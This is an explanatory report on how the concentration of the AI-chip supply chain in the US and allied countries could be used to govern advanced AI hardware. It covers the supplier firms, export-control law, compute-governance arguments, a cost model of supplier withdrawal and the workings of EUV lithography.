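# The concentration of the semiconductor supply chain in allied countries as a means of governing advanced AI hardware

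## How an AI chip is made, and who supplies each step

Companies train and run advanced AI models on AI chips, processors designed for that work and installed by the thousand in data centres. Nvidia, an American company, sells the best known of them, and Huawei's Ascend line is the leading Chinese alternative. The number and quality of these chips largely determine how much compute, or calculation, a developer can put into a model. No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. Hundreds of specialised companies take part, and the hardest to replace are from the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

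The United States has defence treaties with four of the other five supplier states, and the fifth, Taiwan, is a partner without a treaty. The political claim based on this alignment is that these governments, acting together, could decide who gets advanced AI hardware and on what terms. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, has urged them to do much of this by controlling exports of machines, materials and software to China. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the concentrated supply chain among the reasons governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms, which people can copy and share. Whether the claim holds depends on the step. A chokepoint is a step with very few suppliers and no adequate substitute within the time that matters, so a high market share alone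 is not enough. Nvidia's H200, a chip announced in 2023, passes through most of the steps in question.

### Design and the blank wafer

Nvidia owns no chip factory. Its engineers describe what the circuit should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns that description into a layout of some 80 billion transistors and checks it for errors. Three vendors dominate the market for this software: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, an American business with a German owner. In *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Lin put the American share at 96 per cent, using industry data from about 2019 to 2021, and presumably counted Siemens EDA as American. Designers also license ready-made circuit blocks, known as core intellectual property. American firms held 52 per cent of that market, and Arm, a British company with a Japanese owner, held 43 per cent.

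Despite these large shares, Lin doubts that design will stay easy to control. Software and licences cross borders more easily than machines, and China, Taiwan, South Korea and several European countries already design logic chips, which perform calculations rather than store data.

The physical work starts with a wafer. A manufacturer grows a cylinder of very pure silicon crystal, slices it into discs 30 centimetres across and polishes them. The leading suppliers are Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan, with smaller rivals in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea. Japan also held 88 per cent of the market for wafer handlers, but that share can mislead. Lin describes the technology as relatively simple, and firms in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China also make handlers, so a buyer that lost its Japanese supplier could probably find another.

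### Printing, etching and inspection

The wafer then goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. For the H200 this is TSMC of Taiwan. Machines in its fab, or chip factory, build up the circuit in dozens of layers over roughly three months, repeating much the same cycle for each. A deposition tool lays down a thin film of metal or insulator. A machine called a track coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes under light. A lithography machine projects that layer's pattern onto the resist from a plate called a photomask. The track then develops the resist, which removes parts of it, and etching tools carve away the film exposed underneath.

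Lithography affects how small the circuit can be more than any other step. The older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography, passes light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres through water, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Chipmakers also name their process generations, or nodes, in nanometres, although the names no longer match the size of any part of the transistor. According to the OECD, a fab needs EUV machines for nodes of 5 nanometres and below, and AI accelerators for cloud computing are made at nodes of 3 to 5 nanometres. This is normal commercial practice, but immersion machines can also produce advanced chips through repeated exposures, at a higher cost.

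Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks it as the largest chip-equipment maker of that year, with revenue of $27.5 billion. Nikon of Japan held 9 per cent of the market for immersion machines, according to Lin's figures, and ASML held the rest.

The Dutch monopoly depends on suppliers in other countries. Carl Zeiss in Germany makes the lenses for the immersion machines and the mirrors for EUV, which needs mirrors because glass absorbs EUV light. Trumpf, also German, builds the high-power laser that drives the EUV light source. Cymer, a Californian firm that ASML owns, develops the source and makes lasers for the older machines. The Japanese firms JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm are the main suppliers of advanced photoresist. Hoya and AGC, also Japanese, make EUV mask blanks, the almost flawless coated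 plates on which mask makers write the patterns. Lin puts Japan's share of finished advanced masks at 53 per cent, the United States' at 40 and Taiwan's at 7. Two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, sold 96 per cent of the tracks. Two more, JEOL and NuFlare, made 91 per cent of the electron-beam machines that draw patterns without a mask, a method too slow for mass production but useful for prototypes.

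American firms lead in deposition. Applied Materials and Lam Research sold 91 per cent of the plasma deposition tools and all the electrochemical coating tools in Lin's data. American firms also sold 90 per cent of the tools for rapid thermal processing, a brief heating of the wafer. Lin considers this an especially significant chokepoint because several production steps depend on it. American and Japanese firms share the market for etching tools. Applied Materials and Lam sold 84 per cent of the tools that etch conducting films, while Japan's Tokyo Electron led in tools that etch insulators, with 60 per cent to Lam's 36.

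Those figures now overstate the allied countries' share. AMEC, a Chinese toolmaker, was already supplying etching tools for TSMC's 7- and 5-nanometre nodes, though not for the finest features. *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, the CSET project behind Lin's data, compares 2019 with 2024. It reports that Chinese firms gained share in etching and cleaning, deposition, and polishing, while lithography remained a critical constraint for China.

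Between these steps, inspection tools search the wafer for defects, because a fault missed early can waste weeks of later work. KLA, an American company, is the leading maker of these tools and was among the five largest equipment makers of 2025, alongside ASML, Applied Materials, Lam and Tokyo Electron. Lasertec of Japan makes the machines that check EUV masks.

### Memory, packaging and the server

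With ordinary memory, a processor this fast would spend much of its time waiting for data, so the H200 carries six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack consists of memory dies, which are chips cut from a wafer, connected by thousands of vertical links. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), three companies make up the whole market: SK Hynix of South Korea had 50 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung, also of South Korea, had 33 per cent, and Micron of the United States had 18 per cent. SK Hynix had held 64 per cent a year earlier, so the order among the three can change quickly even though no other company has entered the market.

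HBM is built from DRAM, the working memory of ordinary computers. The Chinese company CXMT increased its share of the DRAM market from 4 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 10 per cent a year later. Its share slipped to 9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures in The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Counterpoint expects it to fall further as the Korean firms ship their next generation of HBM. But any HBM maker must first master making good DRAM, so CXMT's position is more important than its market share alone would indicate.

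TSMC cuts the finished wafer into dies and mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them. It calls this form of packaging CoWoS. Independent packaging companies do similar work, and the largest of them, ASE, is also Taiwanese. Counterpoint Research (2025) reported that ASE and its subsidiary SPIL contributed most to that sector's growth in the third quarter of 2025. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, supplies the insulating film used in the base of most high-end chip packages.

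Two kinds of chipmaking tools come mostly from outside the six supplier states. According to Lin's figures, EV Group of Austria had 83 per cent of the market for tools that bond and align wafers, and Singapore had 98 per cent of the market for integrated assembly tools. A coalition that wanted to control every chokepoint in the supply chain would also need Austria and Singapore.

Last, an assembler puts the packaged chips into servers, commonly eight to a machine, and adds networking, power supplies and cooling. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do most of this work, in factories from Taiwan to Mexico and Texas. This is probably the easiest step for a newcomer to learn. The servers then go to the data centre's operator.

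### Market shares, and what they measure

| Step or input | Suppliers and shares | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | United States 96% | about 2019–2021 | Lin |
| Licensed circuit blocks | United States 52%, Arm (UK) 43% | about 2019–2021 | Lin |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) 100% | 2025 | TechInsights |
| DUV immersion lithography | ASML 91%, Nikon (Japan) 9% | about 2019–2021 | Lin |
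| Advanced photomasks | Japan 53%, United States 40%, Taiwan 7% | about 2019–2021 | Lin |
| Resist-coating tracks | Screen and Tokyo Electron (Japan) 96% | about 2019–2021 | Lin |
| Plasma deposition tools | Applied Materials and Lam (United States) 91% | about 2019–2021 | Lin |
| Etching tools, conductors | Applied Materials and Lam 84%, Hitachi and Tokyo Electron (Japan) 16% | about 2019–2021 | Lin |
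| Etching tools, insulators | Tokyo Electron 60%, Lam 36% | about 2019–2021 | Lin |
| Foundry services, all nodes | TSMC (Taiwan) 75%, Samsung (South Korea) 6%, SMIC (China) 5% | third quarter 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron (United States) 18% | second quarter 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| DRAM, all kinds | Samsung 38%, SK Hynix 29%, Micron 21%, CXMT (China) 9% | third quarter 2026 | The Korea Times |

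TSMC's market share depends on how the market is defined. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts it at 75 per cent of foundry revenue, and TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives 72.5 per cent for the previous quarter. Zeng (2026), writing for the research firm IDC, forecast only 44 per cent for 2026, apparently because he measured against "Foundry 2.0", a wider market that includes packaging and testing. All three figures cover chips of every kind, including cheap ones for cars and televisions, so none of them measures TSMC's share of AI chips.

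The definition of "advanced" also varies. TrendForce sets the threshold at the 16/14-nanometre node. By that definition, Taiwan had 68 per cent of world capacity in 2023, the United States 12, South Korea 11 and China 8, as Semiconductor Digest reported. Taiwan's share rises to 80 per cent if only processes that use EUV count, according to van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*. TSMC sets the threshold at 7 nanometres. By that measure, advanced chips brought in 79 per cent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai. That figure describes the mix of TSMC's own sales, not its share of the world's advanced chips.

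Advanced chipmaking capacity is also shifting towards the United States. TrendForce expected Taiwan's share of capacity at 16/14 nanometres and below to fall to 60 per cent by 2027 and the American share to reach 17 per cent. A later TrendForce estimate, reported in SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts* (2025), puts the American share of advanced capacity at about 28 per cent by 2030. Intel and Samsung also compete with TSMC at the frontier. Both had 2-nanometre devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Both companies come from supplier states, so their progress spreads production without reducing the group's control over it.

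A country's share of the supply chain can differ greatly depending on whether companies are counted by headquarters or by factory location. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer* uses the headquarters of the ultimate parent company. But TSMC and Samsung were to own more than half of the advanced capacity that TrendForce forecast for the United States in 2027. Toolmakers' headquarters, factories and customers also follow different geographic patterns, according to Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026* (2026). Headquarters usually matter more for export controls, because their location largely determines which government can give a company orders, but the location of the fabs matters more when assessing the danger that war or blockade poses to Taiwan.

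### Why so few companies remain

According to CSET, only a handful of firms can make money at the state of the art because of rising costs, economies of scale and the clustering of know-how. A leading-edge fab costs well over ten billion dollars, and the next node requires new machines within a few years. A smaller competitor must spend as much on a fab as TSMC does but recover the money from far fewer chips. TSMC's 2025 sales of $122.54 billion were almost ten times the $12.63 billion of Samsung's foundry business, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's operating profit was about $27 billion (58.7 per cent of $46.7 billion in revenue), enough to pay for at least one new fab.

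Experience adds to the advantage. A new process produces many faulty dies at first, and engineers raise the yield by running wafers, tracing faults and adjusting hundreds of steps. The company with the most orders therefore learns fastest, which brings it more orders. This works against Samsung, and Counterpoint regards the yield of Samsung's 2-nanometre process as the key to winning advanced customers. Starting a new process is expensive even for TSMC, whose gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter of 2026. Its finance chief attributed the fall mainly to the cost of starting up 2-nanometre production.

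Suppliers also learn by working together. ASML and Zeiss have developed optics jointly for decades, and toolmakers tune new machines with chipmakers long before volume production begins. Much of what they know consists of habits and fault records within those partnerships, which a newcomer cannot buy. CSET concluded that reproducing the whole chain at home would be incredibly difficult and costly for any country, including the United States. The difficulty that holds China back therefore also makes the United States dependent on its allies.

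### Licences, the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule

Governments use export control law to turn this industrial position into power over buyers. An export licence is a government's permission to sell a controlled item to a given buyer or country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list that describes controlled items by their technical characteristics. A company whose product fits a description may have to apply for a licence before shipping it, and the bureau considers the destination, the buyer and the intended use. In October 2022 the bureau added high-performance chips and the equipment for making them to the list. It also restricted goods for producing advanced chips in China, setting the threshold for logic chips at 16 nanometres, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a guide to the rules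 as of early 2025 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

The Entity List names companies, institutions and people whose activities the US government considers contrary to its national security or foreign policy. A seller needs a licence to supply them with items subject to American controls. The requirement can cover goods that other customers in the same country may buy freely. Huawei is on the list, as are the Chinese memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura. A front company with a new name avoids this requirement until officials find it and add it to the list.

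The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to things made abroad with American technology or equipment. Without it, neither tool would reach far beyond American goods. Suppose a South Korean company builds an etching machine in South Korea for a fab in China. The machine contains control chips made with American tools, which practically every foundry has. Under the December 2024 version of the rule, those chips count as American in origin, and CSIS observes that the rule in effect treats every chip in the world as American. A machine of a covered type that contains even one such chip falls under American controls, so the South Korean company needs an American licence to sell it to the Chinese fab.

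Washington exempted from that version equipment shipped from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls on chipmaking machines, but did not exempt equipment from South Korea or Taiwan. CSIS found that none of the allies had a meaningful equivalent of the rule, and that none had publicly put Chinese AI and chip firms under controls like those of the Entity List. They can generally require licences for particular machines, as the Netherlands and Japan both did in 2023. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers therefore answer first to their own governments, though Washington can threaten to withdraw the exemption if it finds either government too lenient.

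## Why a small number of suppliers could make AI chips governable

Export controls let a government block chip sales. Whether they also give it influence over AI depends on how much developers can do without enough chips. Sastry and colleagues think that a frontier developer short of chips can do rather little, and that chips are also the easiest of a developer's inputs to govern.

Training compute for notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years. The amount of computing a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so much of the growth came from developers spending more to buy more chips. They kept doing so because larger training runs reliably produced better models. Serving a finished model to the public also takes thousands of chips, so a shortage limits deployment as much as research.

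### What sets compute apart from data, algorithms and models

The second half concerns four properties of compute: governments can detect it, withhold it and count it, and few companies supply it.

A large cluster of AI chips is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a 20,000-chip machine at Amazon's cloud business, which uses 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, or more than 25 megawatts in total, before cooling and networking. A site that size needs permits and a large power connection, and it is usually visible in satellite images. An operator could still put one underground or inside another industrial plant, and an image of a data centre does not show whether the machines inside are training a model or serving web pages.

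Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and a chip that is running one calculation is not available for another. By contrast, once someone publishes a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model, others can copy it at almost no cost and the publisher cannot recall it. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the encryption algorithm RSA.

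Officials can also count chips and grade them by operations per second, memory, and the speed at which they exchange data, whereas nobody has a comparable measure for the skill of a research team. Concentrated supply strengthens the other three properties, because having few makers means officials have fewer places where they need to count chips or withhold them.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute against the other inputs and against the finished model:

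| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, and they are less clear-cut than the usual summary of the argument. Data, algorithms and models get a "medium" for excludability, presumably because a company can keep them secret until it publishes them or they leak. Few companies make frontier models, so governments could also try to govern AI through those companies. But unlike a stolen chip, a leaked model can be copied again and again, so one leak permanently ends that control.

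A fixed stock of chips can also do more each year as algorithms improve. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) puts that improvement at about 400 per cent a year. He expects better algorithms and cheaper hardware together to make a costly capability about ten times cheaper within roughly twelve months. A buyer cut off from new chips would gain only from the algorithms. If 400 per cent means a fivefold gain, and if the better algorithms reached that buyer, its existing chips could after two years do work that would have needed 25 times as many at the start. A rival with the same algorithms and more chips would have moved ahead in the meantime. Withholding chips can therefore preserve a lead or delay a dangerous capability, but it probably cannot deny a buyer that capability permanently.

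### Denying chips, attaching conditions and keeping count

Governments could use the concentration of supply for three purposes, which need different things to go right.

Supplier states can deny a buyer chips or the means of making them. CSET recommended a narrow version of this, in which they would refuse to sell China EUV and immersion lithography machines, as well as advanced photomasks and photoresists, but still allow most commercial sales of finished chips. China would then still need imported chips, which the supplier states could withhold later. A government that refuses both the machines and the chips causes an immediate shortage but gives up that leverage.

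Suppliers can also sell chips with conditions attached. A seller might forbid work on nuclear weapons, or require the buyer to keep the chips at a declared address. Sastry and colleagues discuss more ambitious conditions that engineers would build into the hardware, such as a physical limit on how many chips can work together, or a lock that blocks large training runs unless several parties consent. Written conditions work only if the seller can detect a breach and penalize it, normally by refusing to supply more chips.

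The third purpose is to know how many AI chips exist and where they are. Because so few companies make them, an international registry could start with those companies' production records and then log each transfer. Governments can also ask the owners of data centres. A US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, required companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters. Even if nobody is refused a chip, governments could use this information to anticipate what a rival could train and to support a limit agreed by all states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes research into controls on specialised chips for such a limit.

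The fact that governments can govern chips does not settle whether they should use any of these measures. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" reports that its authors disagreed about which measures, if any, were desirable. It warns that monitoring could expose private data and commercial secrets, and that control over compute could concentrate power in whoever exercises it.

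### Seeing flows and cutting them

Political scientists had a theory of this kind of power before AI chips became a subject of diplomacy. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can use it against others. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the condition as an actor exploiting its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Hubs can form without anyone planning them, because companies seek economies of scale and newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections. The busiest firms also learn fastest, which is much the same process that left TSMC so far ahead.

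Control of a hub can let a state watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"), and Farrell and Newman show that a state can have one power without the other. Banks in more than 200 countries send payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels. Together, the United States and its European allies could both read that traffic and cut a country off. On the internet, the United States could collect enormous amounts of data from American companies without its allies' consent, but it had no legal means of making those companies exclude other states.

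To control a hub, a state needs legal jurisdiction over it and institutions able to give it orders. The European Union had SWIFT on its territory, but it lacked an agency like the US Treasury's sanctions office and could act against SWIFT's users only when its members agreed unanimously. The chip industry has a similar mismatch. The Netherlands has ASML but no real equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule, while the United States needs foreign factories. Farrell and Newman expect that states will have to coordinate when several of them share the hubs.

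"Weaponized Interdependence" draws its detailed evidence from finance and the internet, and mentions supply chains only in passing. The two effects it describes, monitoring a network and cutting others off from it, probably work differently for chips. Banks use SWIFT for every payment, so whoever can read the messages sees the whole flow, but a chip leaves TSMC only once. The supplier states can monitor and control it well until it is sold, but may be able to do neither afterward.

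Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who developed the theory of interdependence in the 1970s, were more optimistic. They held that dependence usually runs in both directions and that new hubs appear over time. Farrell and Newman reply that established networks resist change in the short to medium term, though they accept that some markets, such as oil with its many sellers, have no hub to seize. A network that lasts ten years and then disperses would fit both positions, so for AI chips the disagreement is about how long the present suppliers will remain irreplaceable.

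### What a withdrawal costs the buyer

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) measures a supplier's power over a buyer as the difference between the buyer's profits with access to the supplier's goods and its profits without them. This difference is also the most the supplier can demand, because the buyer would do better to refuse any demand that cost it more. A supplier state can therefore gain power either by making exclusion more costly or by making access more valuable. The second option is the economic case for CSET's advice to keep selling chips.

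One part of their model needs only two numbers. Suppose a buyer combines several suppliers' versions of an input. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily it switches between versions when their relative prices change, and the model requires σ to be above 1. Under the usual assumption that σ is constant, the cost of a unit of the combined input is

P = (Σ aₖ pₖ^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ)),

where pₖ is supplier k's price and aₖ is the weight of its version in the buyer's production. Each supplier's share of the buyer's spending equals its term's share of the sum. If suppliers with a combined share s withdraw, the sum shrinks to (1−s) of its former size, and the cost of the input rises by the factor

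(1−s)^(−1/(σ−1)).

With σ = 2 the exponent is −1, so withdrawing 90 per cent of supply raises the cost tenfold (1/0.1 = 10). With σ = 5 the exponent is −1/4, and the same withdrawal raises the cost by only 78 per cent.

| Share withdrawn (s) | Cost factor, σ = 2 | Cost factor, σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.19 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1.78 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.16 |

The buyer's cost rises slowly at first and then very fast as more supply is withdrawn. When σ is 2, withdrawing the first 9 per cent of supply raises the cost by about 10 per cent, while going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies it by ten. At 100 per cent, nothing is available at any price.

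Suppose a buyer of high-bandwidth memory buys from each maker in proportion to its market share, so that Micron supplies 18 per cent. If Micron alone stopped selling to it, the buyer's cost would rise by about 5 per cent with σ = 5, or 22 per cent with σ = 2. If the two Korean makers had already stopped, the cost would be 1.5 to 5.6 times its old level, and the buyer would get no memory at all if Micron stopped too. Micron would also be the only seller to a desperate customer. The last supplier to join a coalition is therefore the one it most needs and the one with the most to gain by staying out.

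The formula omits this temptation because Clayton and colleagues hold prices constant. It also omits capacity limits. A holdout with a tenth of the market could not quickly fill everyone else's orders, so the real cost would probably be higher. The formula describes the medium run, when the buyer has had time to rearrange its production. In the first months substitution is harder, so σ is effectively lower, and as σ approaches 1, losing even a small supplier becomes ruinous.

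Domestic production makes the buyer less vulnerable to an embargo. The formula covers only the basket of foreign inputs, but in the full model the buyer can also shift towards its own producers. Clayton and colleagues assume that home and foreign versions of an input replace each other half as readily as foreign versions replace one another, which means an elasticity of 2.5 where σ is 5. On that assumption, a complete foreign embargo would multiply the input's cost by about 7.4 for a buyer that already gets 5 per cent of it at home, and by about 2.9 for one that gets 20 per cent. A modest domestic industry can therefore greatly weaken a chokepoint, provided its products really do the same job. If home-made lithography machines could not print the required circuits, their market share would not show how well the buyer could withstand an embargo.

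No single value of σ suits the whole chip industry. In their main estimates, Clayton and colleagues use 6 for goods and non-financial services and 1.78 for financial services. At those values, when a coalition's share drops from 90 to 80 per cent, the cost factor falls from about 19 to 8 in finance, but only from 1.6 to 1.4 in goods. They conclude that a rival with 10 per cent of the market would let a small or medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure. For a machine with no working alternative, σ must be far below 6, while for wafer handlers, which firms in several countries make, it could well be above 6. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that broad averages hide such differences, noting that China may dominate particular minerals that chipmaking needs.

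A state can also coerce companies directly instead of going through their governments. In a separate paper on the choice of targets, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger point out that a demand may burden a company only slightly and still be very valuable to the state that makes it. A cloud company that wants its next shipment of chips might agree to report large training runs long before its government would sign a treaty requiring such reports. The advantage of working through governments is that they can reach domestic firms over which the supplier has little direct influence.

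### Whether using a chokepoint destroys it

Cutting off a rival also shows the rival where it is vulnerable. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications that international trade relied on, and Germany responded to British control of undersea cables by trying to develop wireless. Farrell and Newman see the same reaction to the US government's initial decision to exclude ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from global supply chains. That decision appears to have led the Chinese government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers and to emphasize domestic manufacturing more.

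The economic model formalises this objection. In the model, governments that expect coercion subsidise domestic alternatives and restrict the foreign input. In the simplest version, every country cuts itself off entirely and is worse off than it would be without coercion. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a dominant power can gain by committing itself to restraint, because others then stay in its network. The danger is greater because, under the cost formula, a target can escape most of the pressure without replacing the whole supply.

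Allies may react in the same way. Some former American and Dutch officials interviewed for *Challenges to Chokepoints* had worried that heavy use of the foreign direct product rule would lead allied companies to design American parts out of their machines.

However, a chokepoint gives a government no leverage over buyers who know it will never be used. Waiting may not preserve the advantage either, because a chokepoint can disappear for reasons unrelated to its use. CSET described unprecedented Chinese subsidies for chipmaking while it was still urging the supplier states to adopt these controls. This evidence is only suggestive, since the American action against ZTE may already have alarmed Beijing. Several of the American officials who spoke to Dylan wished they had moved faster or gone further, though they were judging their own policy in hindsight.

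Whether to use this leverage now or preserve it depends on how much controls speed up substitution and when the advantage matters most. Someone who thinks the next few years of AI development will be decisive could reasonably use up leverage that would have lasted until the 2040s. There is more reason to hold back if the goal is lasting rules on how all countries use AI chips. A slow series of partial controls may be worse than either course, because the buyer gets warning with each step and has time to stockpile and invest. The purpose of the controls also matters, since a registry gives a buyer much less reason to build its own industry than an embargo does.

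### Six conditions for control

For the supplier states to control advanced AI hardware together, six conditions have to hold, at least roughly.

The buyer must have no timely substitute. In the formula, this means a low σ and a small domestic share. Both can change as the buyer invests, so evidence on Chinese substitution is very important. How long the buyer must go without a substitute depends on the aim. Three years might be enough to protect a lead in one generation of models but would be far too short for a permanent rule.

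The supplier states must also agree, and keep agreeing even as they have to give up more to cooperate. Each needs the political will to block sales and the legal authority to do so. An agreement that covers most of the market may achieve little if a supplier outside it can serve the same customers.

For this approach to work, companies in the allied countries must protect their trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues contrast chips, which are hard to copy, with information, which is easy to copy. But the ability to make chips consists largely of information: machine designs, process recipes and engineers' experience. Governing chips through a small number of suppliers assumes that the list of suppliers stays the same, and stolen knowledge could help a country that buys chips add its own firms to that list.

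Unless sellers can track chips after the sale, a registry goes out of date and nobody can enforce conditions on use. Resale also undermines denial, because a smuggler is in effect one more supplier. If a tenth of a buyer's former supply still arrives through middlemen at the old price, s cannot exceed 0.9. With σ = 2, the cost factor then cannot exceed 10, even under a complete official embargo.

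The supplier states must be able to bear retaliation. The formula counts only the buyer's losses, but the suppliers lose sales and may lose access to something they need. If their opponent controls nearly all of another input, the same formula applies to their losses. Dylan sets a demanding test for a single middle-sized country. The loss must hurt its opponent more than it hurts the country itself, and the country must be able to withstand escalation in other fields, such as finance or security.

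The sixth condition is that the factories keep operating. The concentration that makes AI chips governable also exposes their supply to a single disaster. If war or blockade stopped production in Taiwan, there would be few advanced chips to offer anyone. Clayton and colleagues measure power by the difference between what a buyer gets if it complies and what it gets if it refuses, and that difference would nearly disappear.

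## The extreme ultraviolet lithography machine and its single maker

The EUV machine would probably take a buyer longer to replace than any other chipmaking tool. ASML charges around $250 million for each one, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). China has never received one and is trying to build its own.

### From tin droplet to printed wafer

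A lithography machine prints finer features if it uses light of a shorter wavelength or gathers that light over a wider angle. Engineers express this with the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather and focus. The factor k₁ covers other improvements to the optics and the process. An immersion machine with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, an NA of 1.35 and a k₁ of 0.27 prints features of about 39 nanometres. A standard EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, an NA of 0.33 and a k₁ of 0.32, prints features of about 13 nanometres. ASML's newest model raises the NA to 0.55 and prints features of about 8 nanometres.

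Light of that wavelength is difficult to make. According to ASML, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin through a chamber at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* explains that a much stronger pulse then turns the pancake into plasma, a gas so hot that the tin atoms lose up to 13 electrons. The plasma gives off EUV light, along with much else. The machine repeats this 50,000 times a second to get enough light for mass production.

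A curved mirror called the collector catches the light and sends it on. Flying tin fragments would soon ruin this mirror, so a stream of gas reacts with them and carries them away. Collectors in current machines last well over a year, according to Bits&Chips. A source that kept its collector less clean would be under repair much of the time.

Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so mirrors guide it through a near-vacuum for the rest of its path. Each mirror has about 50 pairs of very thin molybdenum and silicon layers and loses about 30 per cent of the light that hits it. In a standard machine the light meets four mirrors that shape the beam, then the mask, which is a patterned mirror, then six more mirrors that shrink the image to a quarter of its size. After these 11 reflections about 2 per cent of the light remains (0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02). If each mirror reflected 65 per cent instead of 70, less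 than 1 per cent would remain and the machine would print at less than half the speed. A competitor therefore needs excellent mirrors as well as a powerful source.

The light finally reaches the wafer, which sits on a moving stage. The machine prints one field of up to 26 by 33 millimetres, moves the wafer and prints the next. Every layer must line up with the ones beneath it, and ASML's NXE:3800E aligns them to within 0.9 nanometres, according to van Gerven's *ASML’s high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*.

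### The companies behind ASML

ASML assembles most of its machines in Veldhoven, in the south of the Netherlands, and had 5,100 suppliers in 2025. For many EUV components, it relies on a single supplier for each, because the parts are so specialised that paying two companies to make the same one rarely makes economic sense.

ASML depends on Zeiss more than on any other supplier. Zeiss is the only source of the mirrors, collectors and optics that shape the beam, and its capacity limits how many machines ASML can build. If Zeiss stopped production for a prolonged period, ASML would in effect be unable to do business, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. Trumpf, which supplies the carbon dioxide laser that fires at the tin, developed the technology with Zeiss and ASML, including the hydrogen flow that keeps tin off the laser's optics, according to TRUMPF's *Next year there’ll be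 smartphones with EUV chips*. ASML's American subsidiary Cymer began working on EUV sources in 1997, long before any chipmaker could use one.

According to ASML's *2025 Tax Report*, 70 per cent of its research staff work in the Netherlands and most of the others in the United States, while its Dutch company owns 95 per cent of the patents. The hardware is less concentrated in the Netherlands, since the Dutch, German and American governments each have jurisdiction over a part of the machine that ASML could not quickly replace. Any of them could probably halt production, but that would also hurt TSMC, Samsung and Intel, whereas blocking a single sale would do much less damage.

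### Washington's say over a Dutch machine

EUV lithography began in Japan and the United States. Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, showed the first EUV images in 1986, and Bell Labs in the United States published work on a similar wavelength in 1991. During the 1990s three American national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley and Sandia, studied the basic technical obstacles in partnership with a consortium of companies called EUV LLC. The Dutch company ASML obtained a licence to the results, but Canon and Nikon, then among the leaders in lithography, sought licences and did not get them. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, an American competitor that had also sought a licence, and it later acquired Cymer.

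The machine therefore contains American research and American parts, so the US government had both an interest in where ASML sold it and some legal control over it. ASML lists EUV systems among the products that need export licences under Dutch, US and other laws.

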